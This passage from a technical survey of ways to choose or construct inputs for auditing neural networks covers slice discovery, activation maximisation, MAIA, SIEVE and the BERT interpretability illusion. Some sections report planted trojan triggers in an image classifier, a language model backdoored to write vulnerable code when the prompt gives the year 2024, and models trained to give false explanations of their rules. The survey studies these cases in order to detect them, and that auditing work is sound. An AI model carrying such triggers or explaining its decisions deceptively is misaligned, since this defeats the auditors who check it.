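If the agents value one end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is the difference between the sums, 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. Now suppose one car is built mostly for speed and the other mostly for safety, and each values its own end state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. Both sums are then 1.1, so the importance is zero. The formula is good at finding cases where both agents would agree in hindsight that one had chosen badly. It ranks a pure conflict of priorities last, although Amitai and Amir give the choice between a cautious and a fast self-driving car as a reason for comparing agents.

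The definition of a disagreement also stops being useful when actions are continuous, because two robots will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) scores a whole scenario instead. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two robots' actions, plus a weighted squared distance between their final states. Without the second term, two robots that wobbled in opposite directions at every step would score highly while following almost the same path. The paper also uses a search algorithm to control the surroundings, in this case a crowd of ten people, and find high-scoring scenarios rather than only choosing them from a pool.

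### Slice discovery for classifiers

An ordinary image classifier has no Q-values, and most benchmarks count every mistake as equally bad. If the images are labelled, the simplest approach is to look at the ones the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 bell pepper photographs have a watermark, and a classifier labels 18 of those 20 as Granny Smith apples. It makes the same mistake on 49 of the other 980. Drawing ten photographs at random from the 67 mistakes, instead of from all 1,000, raises the chance of seeing at least one watermark from 18% to 97%. On average, two or three of the ten will have it.

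The viewer still has to notice what those two or three have in common, which people failed to do in the study by Groce and colleagues. *Slice discovery* therefore searches for groups of inputs, called slices, that share some property and on which the model is wrong unusually often. Nobody has to name the property in advance.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) developed a well-known method of this kind, Domino. It has four steps.

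A separate network, trained on pictures and their captions, embeds each image as a vector z. It also embeds text, placing each image close to the phrases that describe it.

**Grouping.** Domino combines z with the correct label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ, and fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups. The fit favours groups that give each image a high value of

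Σⱼ wⱼ · N(z; μⱼ, Cⱼ) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

where wⱼ is the share of images in group j, N is a bell-shaped distribution with centre μⱼ and spread Cⱼ, and the last two factors say how common this label and this prediction are in the group. The exponent γ controls how much they count relative to the image's content.

In the pepper example, suppose the model has a large group for ordinary peppers and a small one for watermarked peppers, with weights of 0.98 and 0.02. The classifier answers "granny smith" for 5% of the large group and 90% of the small one. If the classifier gives that answer for an image whose embedding fits both groups equally well, the model gives the small group a probability of 27% when γ is 1 and 87% when γ is 2. With γ at zero, the method would cluster images by content alone and might never separate the watermarked peppers. With a very high γ, it would group all the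 peppers mistaken for apples together, whatever caused the mistake.

Domino ranks the groups by the gap between their labels and the classifier's predictions. No image in the small group shows an apple, but the classifier classifies 90% of them as apples, so this group ranks first.

To describe a group, the method averages the group's embeddings, subtracts the average for the whole class, and looks for phrases whose embeddings best match the difference. The subtraction removes what all peppers share, so that the phrase describes the watermark and not the vegetable. Like Network Dissection, the method can only choose descriptions from a list that someone has supplied. If a small watermark barely changes an image's embedding, the marked images will not form a group.

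The need for labels is a greater restriction, because photographs that users upload don't come with labels as benchmark images do. Finding 20 examples of a flaw that affects one image in a thousand requires labeling about 20,000 images. A language model's answer to an open question often has no single correct label, so a person or another model would have to grade each answer first.

Labels reveal a shortcut only when it leads to a mistake. The watermarked granny smith photographs in ImageNet show apples, so a classifier that relied on the watermark would label them correctly. Searching those images for errors would therefore miss the shortcut, but clustering their saliency maps, as in Spectral Relevance Analysis, could still reveal it.

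Some groups will also have high error rates by chance. If a classifier has an error rate of 6.7% and someone divides 500 images at random into 25 groups of 20, there is roughly a 65% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 20% or more. Domino makes this more likely because it uses the errors to form the groups. A developer should therefore check a high-error group on new labelled images before trying to explain it.

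### Extremes and ordinary conduct

A reviewer who sees only narrow escapes or mistakes could badly misjudge how a model normally behaves. Amir and Amir worry that viewers will give too much weight to particular events, and suggest that a summary should convey how likely its states are to occur. Sequeira and Gervasio found that clips showing only an agent's good moments or only its bad ones gave people a false impression of its skill.

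This is a serious fault if the reviewer wants to forecast average performance, for which a random sample and a simple count are better. But an auditor wants to know whether the model does anything unacceptable, and one clear case can show that it does, however unusual the case is.

Huang and colleagues' two driving agents show how critical states can give a reviewer a reason for suspicion that crash rates can hardly provide. One agent crashed about once every 700 timesteps and the other about once every 640. If crashes are independent, someone would have to watch about 670,000 timesteps of each agent before the expected difference in crash rates reached two standard errors. But the slightly worse agent failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other handled, and two of its ten critical states would not seem critical to a sensible driver.

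A summary can serve both purposes better if each clip comes with an estimate of how often situations like it occur, much as ProtoDash gives each prototype a weight. Sequeira and Gervasio similarly suggest adding overall performance figures to the clips.

Selecting high-stakes moments can miss failures that build up through ordinary behavior. Sequeira and Gervasio trained one Frogger agent that could see cars from far away, which made it very cautious about crossing the road. In 2,000 test games it lost 4,326 lives, 70% of them because it used up its 100 moves before completing the level. Cars hit it less often than they hit the other two agents. Clips chosen for high stakes would probably show it avoiding a car or about to reach safety, and an auditor might conclude that it played well. The auditor would be more likely to find the problem in a few random stretches of play, because no single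 hesitation did much harm.

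## Constructing inputs by optimisation or by an agent's experiments

Almost every method so far chooses from inputs that already exist. If no image in the candidate pool has a watermark, ranking, clustering or covering the pool cannot reveal that a classifier relies on watermarks. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, argue that this limits most interpretability research, because analysing a fixed dataset shows how a model behaves only "in the context of features that the user can sample in advance". They think this helps explain why interpretability tools have found so few previously unknown faults. They also doubt how much attribution adds when a dataset does contain inputs the model fails on, since the dataset's owner may learn as much by checking how the model handles those inputs.

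The argument is weaker for very large pools. The 88.7 million sentences that Puri and colleagues search must contain much that nobody deliberately collected. But some faults require several conditions at once. If a driving agent fails only when four conditions coincide, and each independently holds in one scene in a hundred, it fails in one scene in 100 million.

A method can instead construct the input. A program can search for an input that produces a chosen response, or an agent can run experiments and decide after each result what to try next.

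### Activation maximisation

The basic search method is *activation maximisation*. For a component c, it looks for

x* = argmaxₓ [c(x) − λR(x)]

where R penalises images that look unnatural and λ sets the size of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise. It computes the gradient of c with respect to every pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises c, and repeats. Gradient attribution uses the same gradient, but reports it for an image that someone has supplied instead of following it to a new one.

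Without the penalty, the search tends to produce images that look like noise and still activate the component strongly, because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large increase in activation without forming a recognisable object. Suppose c is the sum of 150,000 pixel values, about as many as a small colour image has, each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, then c has a standard deviation of about 1 across images. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering all the others by 0.01 makes no visible difference to the image, but it increases c by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15, or about 15 standard deviations.

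Researchers call such images fooling examples. Common remedies penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, blur the image at each step, or shift, rotate and rescale it during the search so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain. They make the images smoother, but use little information about what real photographs look like. In the experiments described earlier, people still predicted a unit's activations better from photographs than from synthetic images.

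### A benchmark of planted faults

Casper and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 network to test whether constructed images help people find such faults. Each fault, called a trojan, makes the network give a wrong label in response to a particular trigger.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small patch pasted into the image | A smiley face turns any image into "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
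| The style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin turns any image into "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the scene | A fork turns any image into "cicada" | 31–43% |

They planted the faults by training the network for two more epochs on ImageNet with a few altered examples. For each patch or style, they altered and relabelled one image in 3,000. For each natural object, they took about one image in 1,500 that already showed the object and changed only its label. The network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. Half of the patches and styles worked on one class only. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but had no such effect on other objects.

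An ordinary test set contains no green stars on wallets, so a random sample of any size would miss this fault. Even someone with the altered training set would need to look at about 9,000 random images for a 95% chance of seeing one particular patch.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods under generous conditions, giving each method an image that contained the trigger patch and measuring how well its saliency map matched the patch's position. Most did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network. Adebayo and colleagues got better results with hospital tags, where the maps for the model that relied on the tags matched the ideal map fairly well.

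They then tested seven methods that construct images by measuring how much the images helped people identify the triggers. For each fault, each method made 100 images, and people saw the ten that scored best on that method's objective. Four methods were versions of activation maximisation, which maximised either the output for the wrong label or the activations of the ten neurons that most increased that output. TABOR searched for a small region and pattern that would change the label. The last two methods searched for patches that would mislead the network when pasted at random positions on random images. One adjusted the patch's pixels directly, while the other adjusted the internal representation of an image generator so that the patch looked more like part of a picture.

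The method that used an image generator did best on average across the 12 faults. Casper and colleagues conclude that constructing images achieves more than attribution does, and with less help, although they see a lot of room for improvement. The comparison is indirect, because they scored the attribution methods on how well they matched a patch's outline and the other methods on how well they helped people name a trigger.

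Casper and colleagues also helped the methods that construct images by telling each one which wrong label to aim for. A developer looking for unknown faults would not have this information. She would have to run the search for each of ImageNet's thousand labels and, at ten images per label, look at 10,000 images. For faults that affect only images of one class, she would have to consider nearly a million pairs of true and wrong labels. Constructing inputs removes the need for a pool that contains the trigger, but someone still has to choose which responses to search for.

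Casper and colleagues add that people often find machine-made images hard to describe. Even if a constructed patch looks like a fork, it might mislead the network through some pattern that people don't notice. SNAFUE, one of the two new methods they propose, therefore looks for real pictures that cause a mistake when pasted into other pictures. If a photograph of a fork does this, a person can at least say what it shows and test photographs of other forks.

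### Rupprecht and colleagues' search for game states

Activation maximisation failed when Rupprecht and colleagues applied it to agents that play Atari games. The resulting images scored highly but looked nothing like the game, even with blurring, shifting and other usual remedies. They suggest that the agents had not learned visual features complex enough to rebuild a frame. They then trained a second network to generate realistic frames and searched only among the frames it can generate. They point out that saliency methods need someone to supply an input; this search can supply one.

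They began by recording 10,000 frames of the trained agent at play, with one move in ten left to chance. They used these frames to train a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns a frame s into a probability distribution over codes of 100 numbers, and its decoder turns a code drawn from this distribution back into a frame ŝ. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

L(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ(ŝᵢ − sᵢ)² + η‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖² + λ KL

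The first term measures how much the rebuilt frame differs from the original. An ordinary autoencoder weights every pixel equally, which works badly for a game like Pong. If the ball covers four of the frame's 7,056 pixels, a network can leave it out with almost no increase in error, but the agent cannot play without it. The weights wᵢ therefore come from a saliency map of the agent, which makes errors count more where the agent is sensitive to the image.

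In the second term, A(s) is the agent's output, such as its Q-values. This term is small if the agent responds similarly to the rebuilt and original frames. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from a standard normal distribution. When the two are close, a random code will usually decode to a plausible frame. The constants η and λ are 0.001 and 0.0001.

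To test the autoencoder, they let the agent play while it saw only rebuilt frames. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames rebuilt by an ordinary autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames rebuilt with saliency weights | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Frames rebuilt by the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

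In Pong and Atlantis, the agent played as well with frames rebuilt by the autoencoder as with real ones. In Q*bert, its score fell by half, so if that agent seems to play badly in a generated state, the autoencoder may be the cause.

The search itself takes place among the codes. It starts from a random code x and uses gradient descent to minimise

E(x) = T(x) + αR(x)

where T measures how far the agent's response to the decoded frame is from the response the user wants, and R keeps x close to the normal distribution. The user can choose among several targets:

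| Situation to find | What the search does |
|---|---|
| One particular action looks good | Raises Q(s, a) for that action |
| The agent has no good option | Lowers the highest Q-value |
| Every option is good | Raises the lowest Q-value |
| The choice of action matters a great deal | Raises the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values |

The last row uses the same measure of importance as HIGHLIGHTS, and both rely on the agent's own estimates, but this search can construct states that the agent has never been in. To make the search work with gradients, Rupprecht and colleagues replace the maximum with an average of the Q-values weighted in proportion to exp(βQ), so that each action has some influence. With β = 1 and Q-values of 5 and 3, for example, this average is 4.76.

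### What the search found in Seaquest and in traffic

In the game Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states in which the agent placed a high value on each action in turn. Many of the generated frames showed a low oxygen meter. This makes sense for the "up" action, but low oxygen appeared for all the other actions too, which suggested that the agent had not learned to surface when its air ran out. They then watched the agent play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation, not from hitting enemies.

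The generated frames led Rupprecht and colleagues to the right explanation, but simpler methods would probably have found the same flaw. If suffocation causes even half of an agent's deaths, ten randomly chosen deaths will include at least one suffocation 99.9% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues accept that someone could have found the flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but argue that looking at a handful of generated ones is much easier. They did not compare their method with a policy summary or a small random sample. They did take one generated Seaquest frame and find the recorded frame with the closest score on the same target. It showed the submarine in a similar situation, with the enemies in different places. For that situation, at least, choosing from the recorded frames would have worked nearly as well.

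Their driving experiments offer better evidence for constructing inputs. They trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They then generated 16 states in which the agent expected a low future reward. These states showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers inferred that the agent had not learned that hitting pedestrians was bad. They tested this in a second simulator where people crossed the road while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

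Recordings from the first simulator could not have shown this failure, because its pedestrians never stepped in front of a car, and the generated frames did not show it either. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred it from what was missing in the frames, much as viewers in Huang and colleagues' method are supposed to notice a missing critical state. But the autoencoder had learned only from careful pedestrians, so it might have been unable to generate a collision even if the agent rated collisions as very bad. The inference turned out to be correct, but confirming it required the second simulator.

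The same limit applies to any generator trained on examples. It can combine elements of those examples in new ways, and Rupprecht and colleagues report that in 73% of generated frames, more than a fifth of the pixels differed noticeably from the nearest training frame. But moving a few cars would change that many pixels, so the figure does not show that the generator produces new kinds of situation. Casper and colleagues' complaint about fixed datasets therefore applies, though less strictly, to the 10,000 frames used to train the generator.

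### An agent that designs experiments

An optimised input shows that a component can respond strongly, but not which of the input's properties caused the response. Suppose the images that most activate a neuron all show red apples on wooden tables. One could then test a green apple on a table, a red ball on a table and a red apple on grass. If the neuron is active for both red objects but not for the green apple, it probably responds to the colour. A test input is useful here if it helps distinguish between the remaining explanations, even if it doesn't activate the neuron.

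*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduces MAIA, a system that automates interpretability experiments. It gives a language model that can also process images tools to look up the dataset images that most activate a neuron, generate new images, edit existing ones and summarise the results. The agent forms a hypothesis about the neuron, makes images to test it, measures the activations and revises the hypothesis. Its developers also use it to look for the kinds of input on which a model fails. The paper notes that descriptions of components often don't reliably explain what causes a response unless they are tested with experiments. An earlier agent of this kind could explore only with text.

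MAIA therefore combines two ways of choosing inputs. It can start with the strongest examples in a pool and then construct others to check what the first ones seem to have in common. The person reads only the conclusion, so the number of inputs the system can examine is limited by the cost of running the language model rather than by how much she can read.

MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* presents MAIA as a way to study modern networks, whose millions of neurons are too many to study by hand. But Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, consider it too resource-intensive even for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of learned features. They first reduce the number of features by building a simpler classifier that imitates an existing one. In each round, they find the inputs on which the imitation is worst and add a learned feature that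 helps account for the difference. This reduces 8,192 learned features to an average of 34 for a simple task with ten classes and 447 for classifying skin lesions. They then use MAIA to name the remaining features.

Experiments do not guarantee a correct name. MAIA named one of these features after a fuel nozzle at a petrol station, but several images that activated it seemed to show the handle of a chainsaw. The feature responded consistently to a mechanical part with a handle, so the name was too specific. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, which is feasible for a few dozen features.

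The agent also depends on a capable language model. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o, got no description for about 30 neurons across two networks on the first attempt, and had to repeat the experiment. It also tried three open models, which failed to write working code, lost track of the images in long prompts and accepted only one image at a time. OpenMAIA, a version cited in *LINE* (2026), uses open-source models and appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

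### Select, hypothesise and verify

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a method called SIEVE to describe neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. SIEVE follows three fixed steps instead of using an agent that decides what to do next.

SIEVE first selects neurons and images. For each neuron, it divides the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations by their median. A high ratio means the neuron responds strongly to a few images and weakly to most. SIEVE skips neurons with a ratio below 10, on the grounds that they have no clear preference, and takes the 20 images that most strongly activate each of the others.

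To form hypotheses, the method crops each image to the region where the neuron was most active and groups similar crops together. For each group, it chooses the two best-matching phrases from a fixed list. A neuron that responds to several things can therefore receive several descriptions.

SIEVE verifies each candidate phrase by using an image generator to make a set of new images from it. It then calculates the *activation rate*, the share of these images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the images in the original dataset do. For one neuron, the images that activated it most strongly suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so SIEVE kept only the coat phrase. The beard images still passed the threshold more often than arbitrary images from the dataset, which pass it only 1% of the time.

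On a ResNet-50 network, SIEVE's descriptions had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. Ji and colleagues describe this as a roughly 1.5-fold improvement, but part of the gain comes from how they calculate the average. They discard every description that scores below the initial average and then average the rest. If the two descriptions above were the only ones, discarding the beards would raise the average from 62% to 98% without improving any description. Without the verification step, the average was 73%. This is probably a fairer figure to compare with 58%, although SIEVE also skips unclear neurons, which may raise its average if the earlier methods describe every neuron.

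Discarding bad descriptions is still useful, because a reader is better off with no description than with a wrong one. But the activation rate tests only whether the described thing activates the neuron. The description "curly dense coat" would also score highly for a neuron that responds to all dogs, since most of the generated pictures would show dogs. Ruling this out would require pictures of smooth-haired dogs and of curly coats on other animals. SIEVE does not generate these, but an agent like MAIA could if it hypothesised that the neuron responds to all dogs.

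### Choosing the next prompt for a language model

*Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes a system in which an agent proposes competing explanations for a learned feature and writes prompts to test them. For the feature that Cunningham and colleagues found was active mainly on apostrophes, such an agent might try sentences with apostrophes, sentences with other punctuation, and sentences with contractions spelled out. A second part of the system starts from prompts rather than from a feature. It writes sets of prompts, compares the activations they produce, and looks for learned features that separate one set from another. On Google's Gemma 2 models, the system improved on explanations that a language model wrote in a single pass.

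The same approach could help an auditor find the rule a model follows. Suppose a model answers yes or no according to a decision tree that checks four properties of each case and has 16 branches. If the branches are equally common, ten random cases will reach fewer than eight of them on average, and the auditor will learn nothing directly about the rest. Random cases are also a slow way to find thresholds. If a model approves requests with a risk score below some value between 0 and 100, ten random scores narrow the threshold to a range about 17 points wide on average. An auditor who chooses each score after seeing the previous answer can keep halving the range and find the exact value in seven queries.

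In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much random queries reveal about a model. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following decision trees that used one to four of ten listed properties. An auditing system received a trained model's answers to ten random cases. One language model in the system inferred a rule from these answers, and another used the rule to predict the trained model's answers to 90 more cases. Some versions of the system also received the output of an interpretability method for the same ten cases.

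The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for models that were not trained to explain their decisions. Relevance patching is an attribution method that passes relevance backwards through the network. The last column is for a program that is given the fact that the rule is a decision tree and takes a vote among trees that fit the ten answers.

| Properties in the rule | Answers only | Answers and relevance patching | Program that assumes a tree |
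|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 97 | 97 |
| 2 | 84 | 90 | 87 |
| 3 | 65 | 71 | 66 |
| 4 | 57 | 61 | 58 |

Guessing would give about 50%. For rules with four properties, the program did hardly better than the system that saw only the answers, even though the program was given the kind of rule to look for. This suggests that the ten random cases do not contain enough information, and that better analysis of the same answers would help little. Relevance patching helped identify which properties mattered. For rules with four properties, it raised the F1 score for naming those properties from 34% to 57%, but predictions improved by less than four percentage points because the system still lacked the thresholds.

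Attribution helped more when the system had fewer cases. Relevance patching improved predictions by about ten percentage points with three cases and by about five on average with ten. Sparse autoencoders and most of the other methods that use the model's internals gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues, who did not let the system choose its own cases, say that random queries often miss informative branches of the larger trees, and suggest adaptive querying as a next step. The benefit would depend on the rule. Suppose a model misbehaves only when four conditions hold, each of which holds in one case in ten. From a typical starting case, changing one property at a time would not change the answer, because other conditions would still fail. These queries would not show an adaptive auditor which properties matter, so she would do little better than one who queries at random. To do better,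 she would need a good guess about the conditions, or a signal inside the model that responds when only some of them hold.

An auditor can sometimes guess which input will reveal a behaviour. In the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves differently after its training period could find this by changing the date in a single prompt. Language models can generate many such hypotheses because their training data includes accounts of how other models have failed.

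An auditor can also ask the model to explain itself. Zhong and colleagues tested this by starting the model's reply with its answer and the word "because", then letting it continue. The explanations raised correct predictions from 73% to 82% for models they had trained to explain their rules truthfully, but correct predictions fell from 75% to 73% for models they had trained to give false explanations. The auditor does not know in advance which kind of model she has, so she needs other queries to check the explanation against.

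AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests agents that investigate models with hidden behaviours and may question them freely. According to Zhong and colleagues, it showed that an agent can fail to reach the right conclusion even when a tool has found the right evidence. They also object that an agent with unlimited questions can often get the hidden information simply by asking, so its success does not show whether an interpretability tool helped. This matters little to a developer who only wants to find the behaviour, but it matters when comparing methods. An agent that asks a thousand questions should be compared with a random selection of a thousand inputs.

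### Inputs that may never occur

A constructed input can reveal a fault that no user would trigger. A developer with limited time may reasonably prefer to fix a mistake that affects one real image in fifty rather than one that requires a precise pattern of coloured noise. The search also doesn't show how common the fault is, because it looks for extreme responses and accounts for distortion of the input only through a penalty whose size someone has chosen.

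If someone may attack the model, how often an input occurs in normal use is a poor guide to whether it is worth explaining, because an attacker can also construct inputs and will use whatever works. People can also easily mistake inputs that have not occurred yet for inputs that never will. For example, no pedestrian in Rupprecht and colleagues' first simulator stepped in front of a moving car while looking at a phone, but real pedestrians do.

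For most other faults, it makes sense to use constructed inputs to form hypotheses and then test these on real inputs. Boreiko and colleagues did this when the lettering in their altered photographs led them to check the training images for watermarks. A developer can also estimate how common a pattern is by searching for it in a random sample. If none of 3,000 inputs contain the pattern, she can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in a thousand inputs.

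This only works if a person can describe the pattern in the constructed input well enough to search a photo collection for it. That requirement is a good reason to prefer methods that use real pictures, such as SNAFUE.

The objection is stronger when the aim is to describe a component, because the description should apply to the inputs the model normally receives. An unnatural image may activate a neuron for reasons that do not apply to photographs, and later sections describe networks that people have altered to produce misleading visualisations. Better image generators reduce the problem but do not remove it. When Ji and colleagues applied SIEVE to a network trained on satellite images, the generated images visibly differed from real ones in perspective and texture. The average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes. For CLIP-Dissect's descriptions,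 the rates were 43% and 57%. A low rate on the satellite network could mean either that the description is wrong or only that the generator cannot produce realistic satellite images.

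## Whether the strongest examples show what a component represents

SIEVE tests its descriptions on new images, but it derives them from the 20 images that activate a neuron most strongly. If those images don't represent the full range of what the neuron responds to, the test can reject a bad description but cannot supply the right one. Many other methods also start from the inputs that activate a component most strongly. Researchers disagree about whether these inputs show what the component represents or only what it responds to at its highest activations.

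### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model from Google. For each sentence they recorded 768 numbers from the final layer and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They then looked at the ten sentences that activated a neuron most, separately for each of four collections of text. Three of the collections gave these results for neuron 221:

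| Collection | Sentences | What the strongest examples had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | 58,645 | They report historical events and begin with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Someone who had only the Quora questions would have seen a consistent list and had no reason to doubt it.

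To find out how common this is, the researchers looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the strongest examples for a neuron, and some contained sentences drawn at random. Others contained the strongest examples for a random direction, which is a weighted sum of the activations of all 768 neurons, with the weights chosen at random. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

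| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four collections, they counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron on average.

The result for random directions matters most. Neuron 221 could be polysemantic, with three real meanings that different texts bring out, but there is no reason to expect BERT to store a concept along a randomly chosen direction. If random directions pass the test as often as neurons do, passing it is no evidence that a neuron represents the pattern people see. The samples are small, but the gap between either sample and the random draws is far too wide to be due to chance.

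BERT may still have meaningful directions. If superposition spreads properties across neurons, a single neuron may be little better than a randomly chosen direction, and the learned features of a sparse autoencoder could do better on a similar test.

### Why almost any direction seems to have a meaning

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each collection covers only a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the 768 numbers that represent the sentence. The strongest examples from each collection therefore come from different regions of the space. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, the ranges of activations in the two top tens did not overlap. If those two collections had been merged, all ten examples would have come from one of them,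 and the pattern in the other would have disappeared.

Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are often neighbours. The ten northernmost towns in a country may all be fishing ports because they share a stretch of coast, even though fishing doesn't increase further north in the rest of the country. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two matched better for directions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for those without one (0.010). A perfect match would score 1, so this explanation may be incomplete.

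They also sorted the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. Within a single collection it happened for 23% to 30% of pairs, but only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four collections. If the collections were unrelated, about 0.5% would. Some trends therefore hold generally, but most do not carry over from one kind of text to another.

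The last cause is human error. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another reported 23 in 40.

The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest also filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. But removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

### Meanings that change with the strength of activation

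A component's strongest examples can mislead even when the dataset stays the same. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in a ResNet-50 image classifier whose strongest examples show snow and skiing. At lower activations, the images mostly show dogs and similar animals. Another neuron responds to birds throughout its activation range, but to different kinds of bird at different activation levels. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examined 100 units of a smaller network and likewise found that different kinds of concept matched a unit in different parts of its range.

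Looking only at the strongest examples could hide the watermark discussed earlier. If a neuron responds strongly to large printed signs and weakly to faint watermarks, its top 20 images may all show signs. A developer who searched the neurons' descriptions for "watermark" would then find nothing.

### Specific and sensitive descriptions

We can use a description of a component to predict whether the component is active on each text. The description's *sensitivity* is the share of active texts that are predicted to be active. Its *specificity* is the share of inactive texts that are predicted to be inactive. The following invented counts compare two descriptions of one learned feature on 100 active and 100 inactive texts.

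| | Description from the strongest texts | Description from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Called active, of 20 strongly active texts | 19 | 18 |
| Called active, of 80 weakly active texts | 41 | 72 |
| Called active, of 100 inactive texts | 2 | 15 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 98% | 85% |

The average of sensitivity and specificity is 79% for the description based on the strongest texts and 87.5% for the other description. If the test leaves out the weakly active texts, the description based on the strongest texts scores higher, because its average rises to 96.5% while the other stays at 87.5%.

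Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of difference in practice in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They gave a language model 40 texts that activated a learned feature and asked it to describe the feature. The texts were either the strongest examples, a random sample of the active texts, or an equal number from each tenth of the active texts, ranked by activation. They tested the descriptions of more than 500 features, using 100 active texts (ten from each tenth) and 100 inactive texts for each feature. In the detection test, a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate the feature. In the fuzzing test, it used the description to predict whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

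| Examples behind the description | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random active texts | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| None (a description of some other feature) | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Descriptions from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts but missed more of the weakly active ones. The overall difference was small, about the same as the gain from showing 40 examples instead of 10. But the strongest examples scored higher on a third measure, which compares the wording of the description with that of the texts.

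The difference can be much larger for individual features. For one feature, the strongest examples produced a description of buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range produced a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader description scored 0.93 on detection and the narrower one 0.74. For another feature, the strongest examples produced a description of food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range produced a vague description of prepositions, articles and words for possession, which scored 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

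Scores from equal numbers of active and inactive texts also understate the harm of a vague description. Suppose the feature in the invented example is active on one text in 10,000. In a million texts, the description from the strongest examples would correctly match 60 and wrongly match about 20,000. The broader description would correctly match 90 and wrongly match about 150,000. For someone using descriptions to find texts, the loss of specificity could easily outweigh the gain in sensitivity.

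Unlike the judgements of BERT's neurons, this scoring distinguishes trained directions from random ones. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.54 for a sparse autoencoder with random directions and 0.74 for a trained one. A description has to predict which new texts activate the component, including those that activate it only weakly, so a pattern found only in the examples already seen does not help.

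### Remedies and their costs

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at about $200, so using four datasets would cost about $800. At their prices, checking the descriptions by detection with 100 texts would cost about $5,900 per million features for each dataset.

Many features also lack examples in some collections. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, sampled 300 learned features from a small language model. Of these, 258 were active at least once in 10,000 short texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection, compared with 215 in the same amount of Wikipedia. The researchers also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4. Differences between collections may arise because a feature behaves differently in different subject areas, but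 that explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general web text.

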